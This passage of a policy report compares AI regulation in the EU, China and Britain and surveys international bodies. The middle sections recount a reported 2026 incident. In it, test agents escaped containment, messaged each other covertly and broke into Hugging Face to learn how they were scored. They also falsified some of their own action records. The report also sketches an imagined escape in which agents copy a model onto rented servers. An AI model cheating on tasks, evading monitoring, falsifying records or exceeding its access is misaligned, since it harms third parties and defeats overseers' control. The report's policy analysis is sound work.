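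The delay did not change the duties on frontier models, so it matters most for ordinary harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool. The omnibus also made some rules stricter. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems built to make sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as general systems that lack reasonable protections against such use.

It also gave the AI Office the job of supervising most products that a company builds on its own model, so the office would be responsible for ChatGPT as well as the GPT model underneath. When investigating such a product, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. A company that obstructs them can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The lawmakers told the Commission to give the office "adequate" staff and money for this, but the omnibus contains no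 figure.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first formal step under the new powers was to send questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Some questions were about security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) connects this to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during tests.

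OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as Constantin relates it. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). In early December the Commission had therefore not opened a formal case against either company, issued a fine or withdrawn a model.

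It also seems to have missed an incident in the spring. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Joana Soares, 2026) says Brussels admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring it.

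### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. The lawmakers wrote in a recital that they wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", so it is hard to apply to something that is not yet a product.

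The Commission, however, told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it requires companies to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The exclusion for testing also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agent reached somebody else's servers, though a company would reply that this exception refers to planned trials, not accidents.

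Both readings are plausible, and the facts of each case could matter more than the general argument. If the escaped agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe, the company clearly had duties for that model, and poor containment could count as a failure to manage its risks. An unreleased model would be a harder case. If the EU's courts sided with the companies on unreleased models, the Act would not cover the period before release, when the best-known failures of control have happened.

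Even a clear win for the Commission might change little in practice. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggested that regulators seek measures to prevent the next incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them.

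### What do China's rules cover?

The main AI regulator in China is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the internet. It and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Providers also have duties concerning discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

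In China, an AI service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, so the system works much like licensing. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 generative AI services.

A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions about 31 listed risks, which mostly concern content, discrimination and people's legal rights. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. The American review framework has no public pass mark, and the EU's Code leaves companies to set their own limits. China sets specific pass marks, but they mainly measure whether a chatbot's answers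 are politically and legally acceptable.

Labelling rules followed on September 1, 2025. Services must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users. The EU introduced similar rules in August 2026, which require chatbots to tell people they are talking to AI and deepfakes to carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

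The CAC uses its powers often. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. In December 2025 it proposed rules for human-like companion chatbots that would require a person to take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. American families are suing over this kind of harm.

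### Does China have rules on loss of control?

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously in their documents, but most of these documents do not bind companies. The clearest example is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which Chinese cybersecurity experts wrote under the CAC's guidance. It makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and also discusses the risk that people might use AI to make weapons. It recommends that developers build in circuit breakers so that a person can step in during an extreme situation. It also proposes grading AI risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. These grades could eventually become a set of triggers, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring the Framework.

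China's Cybersecurity Law is binding, and an amended version took effect on January 1, 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. These are instructions to the government and add no new tests or limits for developers. The law's ordinary duties could still matter if an AI agent broke into a network. Under separate rules from November 2025, a company that suffers a fairly serious cybersecurity incident generally has four hours to report it.

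AI also appears in China's national emergency response plan of February 2025, which covers disasters from earthquakes to epidemics. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that the country needed a system of early warning and emergency response for AI. China's top leaders have given the subject more attention than those of most countries, but the plan only mentions AI and doesn't explain what local officials should do if a model gets out of control.

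China's generative AI rules have a gap that resembles the EU's research exemption. The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the Chinese public. If a model escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou before its release, officials would have to rely on the Cybersecurity Law or on their informal influence over the company. A Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse a direct request from Beijing, so this influence may make up for some of the missing rules. However, outsiders cannot easily tell when officials would use it or what for.

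Responsibility is also spread across agencies. The CAC leads on content, while the industry ministry, the police and others have their own roles. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In August 2025 it published a strategy called AI Plus, which aims for AI agents and devices to be in use across more than 70% of key sectors by 2027. Like the American Action Plan, this strategy is mainly about getting the benefits of AI quickly. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments covering testing and security in December 2024, but these are voluntary. Beijing's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization is about relations with other countries and does not fill these gaps at home.

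### What does Britain's AI Security Institute test?

Britain set up the world's first AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and is much larger than its American counterpart. Its researchers test whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether users can get around the models' safeguards. They also study whether models have abilities that could contribute to a loss of human control, such as copying themselves to another computer.

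The institute's testers found ways around the protections of every system they examined, according to its Frontier AI Trends Report from December 2025. They also found progress. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a general method for getting forbidden biological information from one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, the success rate of the best models rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These were simplified tests in a controlled environment, so the results don't mean that a model could do this unnoticed in the real world.

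A government without this kind of expertise would have to take the companies' word for such results. Taylor (2026) points out in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute also keeps Britain in touch with the countries that build the most powerful systems. But it depends on companies agreeing to share their models, and it cannot block a release or make a company fix a weakness. This lack of power may be part of why companies cooperate, since some might share less with an institute that could punish them.

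### What became of the frontier AI bill?

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies that build the most powerful models. After winning, it set out its programme for government in the King's Speech that July, which included an intention to legislate but no bill. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the legislation. More than two years later, Britain still has no frontier AI act, and existing regulators apply older laws to AI in their own fields.

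Ministers became more active in the autumn of 2026. On October 12 the government announced new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that they included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. But Breese (2026) reported the same month, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

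The most important change may come through a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. In October ministers proposed adding a clause to it. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If it became law, it would remove the institute's main weakness. Inspecting an unwilling company in San Francisco would still be difficult, and a threat to keep a model out of Britain would carry less weight than the same threat from the EU, which is a larger market.

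On November 18 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Several closely match the six questions. The first is that Britain has not defined which harms it wants to prevent or how much risk is acceptable. Others are that it has no legal powers to get access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee also wants controls on how companies train models and use them internally, which is where the EU's powers are most uncertain.

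| Question | European Union | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks and goals does it cover? | Misuse, loss of control and some wider harms | Mainly content; loss of control in non-binding guidance | Hacking, weapons and loss of control in testing; no agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Who is responsible? | The Commission's AI Office for frontier models | The CAC, with the industry ministry, police and others | The AI Security Institute tests; existing regulators apply older laws |
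| What can they compel? | Documents, access, fixes and withdrawal, with fines of up to 3% of turnover. In early December 2026 the Commission had used only the power to ask for information. | Registration, tests, labels and removal of services, all in regular use | No statutory access to models or power to stop them as of mid-November 2026; a clause proposed in October would allow inspections and tests |
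| What triggers action? | 10^25 FLOP for the heavier duties; a serious incident or substantiated concern for intervention | A public launch or forbidden content; no binding trigger for loss of control | A company's agreement to a test |
| What money and staff are there? | About 140 people in the AI Office, 40 of them on safety | Large existing agencies; no public figure for frontier safety | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff |
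| How is it checked and joined up with others? | Scientific panel and courts; doubt about models still in testing | Several agencies with overlapping roles and little outside scrutiny | Parliament scrutinises the government; no required independent check of companies' claims |

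## Who would act in an AI emergency?

American, European and British rules mostly depend on someone noticing a dangerous incident and telling an official in time. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best real test of this so far. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement but could not say that OpenAI's agents were behind it, because neither company knew. The two companies worked out the cause together, and OpenAI decided for itself when to stop.

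### How long did OpenAI take to notice?

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it did not intend to release. The company had turned off some of the models' protections to measure their full abilities, and relied on a closed test environment to contain them.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several early warnings. In late May, staff saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alarm to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. They shut the service down, fixed some of its weaknesses and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand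 how much the agents were communicating.

Agents got onto the internet again on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

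On July 19 OpenAI's staff received another alarm, this time because agents were attacking the company's own computers. While investigating, they found login details for Hugging Face. The two companies compared their findings on July 20 and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI then blocked the test, about three weeks after its staff had first linked an alarm to it and a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the prototype.

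### Who investigated?

In late July, Hugging Face published its own 23-page account, with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

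Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. This would matter in a worse emergency, because responders would depend on such records.

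The investigation was much narrower than an inquiry into an air crash. It concentrated on the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13, and left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove most kinds of non-public information from the published version. The investigators needed an invitation from OpenAI, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need one from Boeing to investigate a crash. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

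The UN's scientific panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, in September, to the incident. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, described three conditions that researchers have for years linked to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its environment does not stop it. In his view, all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

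That is true of Hugging Face's servers, but the agents came from an unusual test. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. The panel's experts were less reassured. They thought that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. In an emergency, the environment is probably the easiest of the three conditions to change, because disconnecting a computer is much faster than retraining a model.

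### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. He alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The company allegedly answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

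OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its own alarm alerted it on July 19. Both accounts are partly true, because the alarm concerned OpenAI's computers and staff needed Hugging Face's help to connect it to the attack on Hugging Face.

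Bonta relied on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state's AI law, SB 53, was less useful. It covers four main kinds of "critical safety incident", two of which require a death or injury (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. This sounds closest to what happened in July, but the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

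Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A court order could have a lasting effect on how OpenAI tests its models, but the state filed its case four months after the attack, which is far too slow for an emergency.

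Other states had also demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release for a coalition of 15 states, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the model as one OpenAI had "released", although the prototype behind most of the attack was for internal use only. Officials' options for dealing with a model depend heavily on whether it is on the market.

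### What could a government have ordered in July?

Suppose an official had learned on July 11 what the agents were doing. The Commerce Department had used export controls a month earlier to take two Anthropic models off the market, but OpenAI's prototype was not on the market. The FBI could have opened a criminal investigation and asked a judge for a warrant. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on frontier models until August 2. Britain's AI Security Institute could only have asked OpenAI for information.

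In practice, an official would probably have phoned OpenAI and asked it to stop the test. OpenAI would probably have agreed, because the attack exposed it to lawsuits and damaged its own systems. Officials would have a harder time if the company disputed the facts or if switching off its own computers no longer solved the problem.

### An imagined escape

Imagine an American developer is testing an unreleased model. On a Friday night, AI agents escape the test environment and copy the model onto rented cloud servers in Virginia, Frankfurt and London. By Saturday morning they have disabled the appointment and records systems of a hospital in each location. The developer can switch off its own computers, but the copies on the rented servers would keep running.

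The hospitals might well notice first, as Hugging Face did. American developers have no general federal duty to monitor their own agents during tests, though NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended detailed logs in October. California requires the largest developers to summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU AI Act requires developers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but lawyers disagree about whether this covers a model still in testing. Britain has no such duty for AI developers.

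Each hospital would report its own breakdown under the ordinary cyber rules. A German hospital would have to give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, under an EU directive called NIS2. A British hospital trust has 72 hours to report under 2018 regulations, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a first notice within 24 hours. But none of the hospitals would know that the others had the same intruder, or that it came from an AI company in California. Somebody would have to put the reports together, and in July that took OpenAI and Hugging Face four days from the public announcement.

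The developer's own report would therefore be the most valuable. California's 24-hour deadline would apply because lives were at risk. According to the law as published on Counsel Stack, the urgent report goes to whichever authority is "appropriate", such as a police or public safety agency, so the company would have to work out whom to call. At federal level, the Super Intelligence Force would also expect to hear immediately, but it has no power of its own to compel a report.

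The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The deadlines are short by regulatory standards, but a system that spreads overnight would do so before either report was due.

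Companies may not meet reporting deadlines either. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages. OpenAI eventually sent the Commission an incident report, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour. This is a fair point about minor misbehaviour in tests, but OpenAI had signed a Code that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

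### Who could order a shutdown?

If the developer refused to stop the model, or wanted more time to study it, American officials would have to improvise. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in a national emergency, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad, so it would not fit an American company's escaped model very well. The most realistic route may be for government lawyers to ask a judge for a temporary order, which the judge could issue within hours.

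California nearly adopted a more direct measure, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Pho, the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks the state made a mistake by settling for the narrower SB 53. SB 1047 would have helped in July, but it covered only the copies under the developer's control, so it would not have dealt with the rented servers in this example.

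The Commission's power to seek a model's withdrawal is designed for products on sale and would be of little use in an emergency on a Saturday morning. National authorities in the EU are better placed to act, because NIS2 lets them give essential companies, including large cloud and data centre operators, binding instructions on how to stop an incident. German officials could therefore act against the Frankfurt servers without deciding whether the AI Act applied.

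Britain has no specific power to stop a dangerous AI system, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations about almost anything. The emergency must threaten serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security, and existing laws must be inadequate. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days. The Act probably gives ministers their broadest available power, and they could use it to close a data centre. They would be reluctant, though, since they did not use it even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

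### Containment and recovery

Cloud companies would do most of the work of finding and deleting copies of the AI agent. They could cancel the accounts under their own terms of service, if someone told them what to look for. The FBI can help with private machines. In 2021 a judge allowed it to remove hackers' software from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. That operation depended on knowing exactly which files to delete, which would be harder with agents that can rewrite their own tools. If copies reached China, officials would also have to use whatever channel Washington and Beijing had by then for communicating about incidents.

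Governments can use their plans for cyberattacks to repair the damage, because recovery work such as restoring a hospital's records from a backup is much the same whether a person or an AI model broke in. A 2016 American directive put the FBI in charge of investigating a major attack and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in EU countries do similar work.

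But cyber plans do not cover when the developer may restart its tests. In July OpenAI restarted after two days, and its agents were back on the internet a day later. The October practices recommend finding the root cause before a restart, but a company can ignore them. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed independent investigations into whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a shorter one first to establish the basic facts. Companies would resist a pause of several months, and an investigator with no legal powers could not require one.

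### Proposals, risk registers and exercises

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and co-authors, examines the American government's readiness for AI emergencies. It considers a model that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It recommends detecting such threats earlier and preparing response plans for specific scenarios. A model escaping human control looked speculative when the paper was published, but that scenario now has the clearest precedent of the three.

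In 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. It recommends that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control, set standards for detecting warning signs, decide in advance when a developer must alert the government, and prepare containment measures. An agreed rule for alerting others would have helped on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge the alarm for themselves.

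In another 2025 RAND paper, Michael Vermeer examined the options that might remain if a hostile AI had already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI systems that would hunt the rogue one. He concluded that these might not work, and that the first two would do enormous damage themselves. This is a strong argument for focusing effort on the stages before an AI spreads.

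Governments usually use a risk register to decide which emergencies to prepare for. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually weakens society or security. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate document. Sudden dangers in the register, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, come with a reasonable worst-case scenario that local planners can prepare for, but AI as a chronic risk has no such scenario. The American government's public National Risk Index covers only natural hazards.

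In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, in which more than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours talking through an attack on a system that used AI. After a second exercise that September, CISA published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents. Companies take part voluntarily. The playbook mainly covers people attacking AI systems, so it would have been of limited help to OpenAI's on-call staff when the attackers were the company's own agents.

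## What can the existing international bodies do?

An AI model can do damage in a country whose government has no authority over the company that built it. OpenAI's agents, for example, took over a German wiki from across the Atlantic. International bodies could help in such cases. At least nine bodies or processes already deal with advanced AI, and they differ mainly in whether they assess evidence, host talks, write standards or create legal duties for states.

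| Body or process | Started | Who takes part | Main job | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Assess evidence | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | About 100 experts; some 30 countries nominate advisers | Assess evidence | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
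| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Nine countries and the European Commission | Compare testing methods | Joint tests of AI agents in 2025 |
| AI summits | November 2023 | Whoever the host invites | Host talks | Safety commitments by 16 companies in Seoul, 2024 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Host talks | First session, July 2026 |
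| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Led by China, which invited all countries to join | Host talks and share technology | A 13-point action plan, which China published with its 2025 proposal |
| OECD work on AI | Principles adopted in May 2019 | 38 member countries and some others | Set standards | A definition of "AI system" that the EU adapted for its AI Act |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | Seven large democracies and the EU | Set standards | Code of conduct for developers, October 2023 |
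| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature in September 2024 | European and other states | Bind states | The first AI treaty open to countries worldwide |

### Who assesses the evidence?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of August 26, 2025. It appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, and they first met in person in Madrid that April. The panel writes an annual report that is supposed to inform policy without telling governments what to do. It cannot demand data from companies, so it relies on published research and whatever developers choose to share.

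The panel released its preliminary report on July 1. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) highlight the report's evidence of human rights violations, growing harms to women and children, and weakened democratic institutions. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigned for a panel of this kind, so they are inclined to favor its work.

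Its shorter briefs may be more useful. The panel followed its September brief on AI agents with one in November on what countries need to manage AI themselves. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A company that tests its model mainly in English could easily miss this. Smaller countries therefore have a good reason to run their own tests, even if they will never build a frontier model.

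The panel overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. The report covers a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI, and both American and Chinese experts have contributed to it. But governments can ignore it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, a few weeks after the first full edition came out, the organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

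The network of AI safety institutes works most directly with AI models. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Commission. In 2025 they jointly tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and compared results across several languages. If two institutes get different results from the same model, they can work out whether the cause is the model or the test, which would be important for any future agreement with a common safety standard.

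However, the network has no right of access to any model, so the American and British institutes still depend on companies' consent. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network removed "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work fairly accurately.

### What have the AI summits achieved?

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries supported the resulting declaration, according to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. They included the United States and China, and agreed that governments needed to work together on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration contained no rules for developers.

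At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. This is the closest the summits have come to a trigger for stopping. But each company sets its own limits, and several have since weakened their earlier pledges to pause.

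The French government shifted attention away from AI's risks at the Paris summit in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, and speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, as RUSI recounts. The final statement dealt mostly with open models, inclusion and help for developing countries. Fifty-eight countries signed it, including China, but Britain and the United States did not (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025)).

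Britain and the United States rejected the Paris summit statement for different reasons. The British government thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would probably have pushed the United States further away.

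India hosted the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and delayed the summit's statement by a day to gather more signatures. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations signed, according to Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*. This time the United States signed too. A day earlier, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted in the Oman Observer). Presumably the Americans could sign because the statement made no demands on them. It described secure and trustworthy AI as "foundational to building trust" (reproduced in The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*), which few governments or companies would object to.

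The number of signatories has roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the commitments have become vaguer. The summits have no permanent staff to check whether those commitments are kept. They have still been useful, since they led to the International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes.

### The UN's Global Dialogue and China's new organisation

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the scientific panel, and limited both to non-military AI. The Dialogue is a place for governments, companies and others to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. It has no mandate to adopt rules.

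Its first session took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face. One discussion of almost three hours covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The most concrete results came from Secretary-General António Guterres, who announced four initiatives:

- a pledge on the safety of children who use AI;
- a network for countries to share expertise on AI;
- a global fund for AI, to help countries that lack the money or skills;
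- a scheme for greater openness about AI's environmental effects.

5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* reports that, on the child safety pledge, Guterres wanted independent safety tests before AI systems reach children. But the four initiatives are voluntary and contain no new safety duties for frontier developers.

The Dialogue's main strength is its membership. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before (allAfrica). In 2024, an advisory body he had set up looked at seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Council of Europe's negotiations and the Bletchley Declaration. Only seven of the UN's 193 members belonged to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global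 South, belonged to none. The advisory body recommended both the panel and the Dialogue, but did not think the world needed a new AI agency yet.

That count is now out of date, because the New Delhi statement alone has 86 national signatories. It also gives a seat in treaty negotiations the same weight as a signature on a vague statement. Still, it explains why many governments prefer the UN to a smaller group, even though a smaller group might agree on stricter rules.

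China has used this gap to argue for an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it a year later. Chinese officials presented it as a way to share AI technology with developing countries and align national rules and standards. This offer will probably appeal to countries left out of the earlier initiatives. But China's proposal did not include inspections of AI developers, and American companies would probably not accept them from a body led by Beijing.

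### Standards without inspectors

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich countries that collects statistics and compares policies. Under its AI Principles, systems should be transparent, secure and accountable, and people should be able to override or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles are not binding, but the G20, which includes China, adopted principles based on them in June 2019.

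The G7 governments began the Hiroshima Process in 2023 because they wanted something more specific for frontier models. Its code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release and protecting models from theft. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code, and 20 organisations had published answers by that April. Readers can compare companies' answers, which is an improvement on a bare promise, but the OECD does not visit the companies to check the answers.

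UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has a much wider membership. According to Hickok and colleagues, its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics was the first widely adopted global standard on the subject. The agency has since published a method that helps governments assess how ready they are to manage AI. This could help a government write its first AI law, but it would not help much with an AI agent that had escaped from a data centre.

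### What did the signatories of the Paris Call promise?

Two more declarations followed in November 2026, after a year of growing diplomatic attention to AI. At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The same week, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led that effort.

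Macron then hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on November 9, most of them by video, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government published the full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It covers misuse, explicitly names loss of control, and contains three main commitments.

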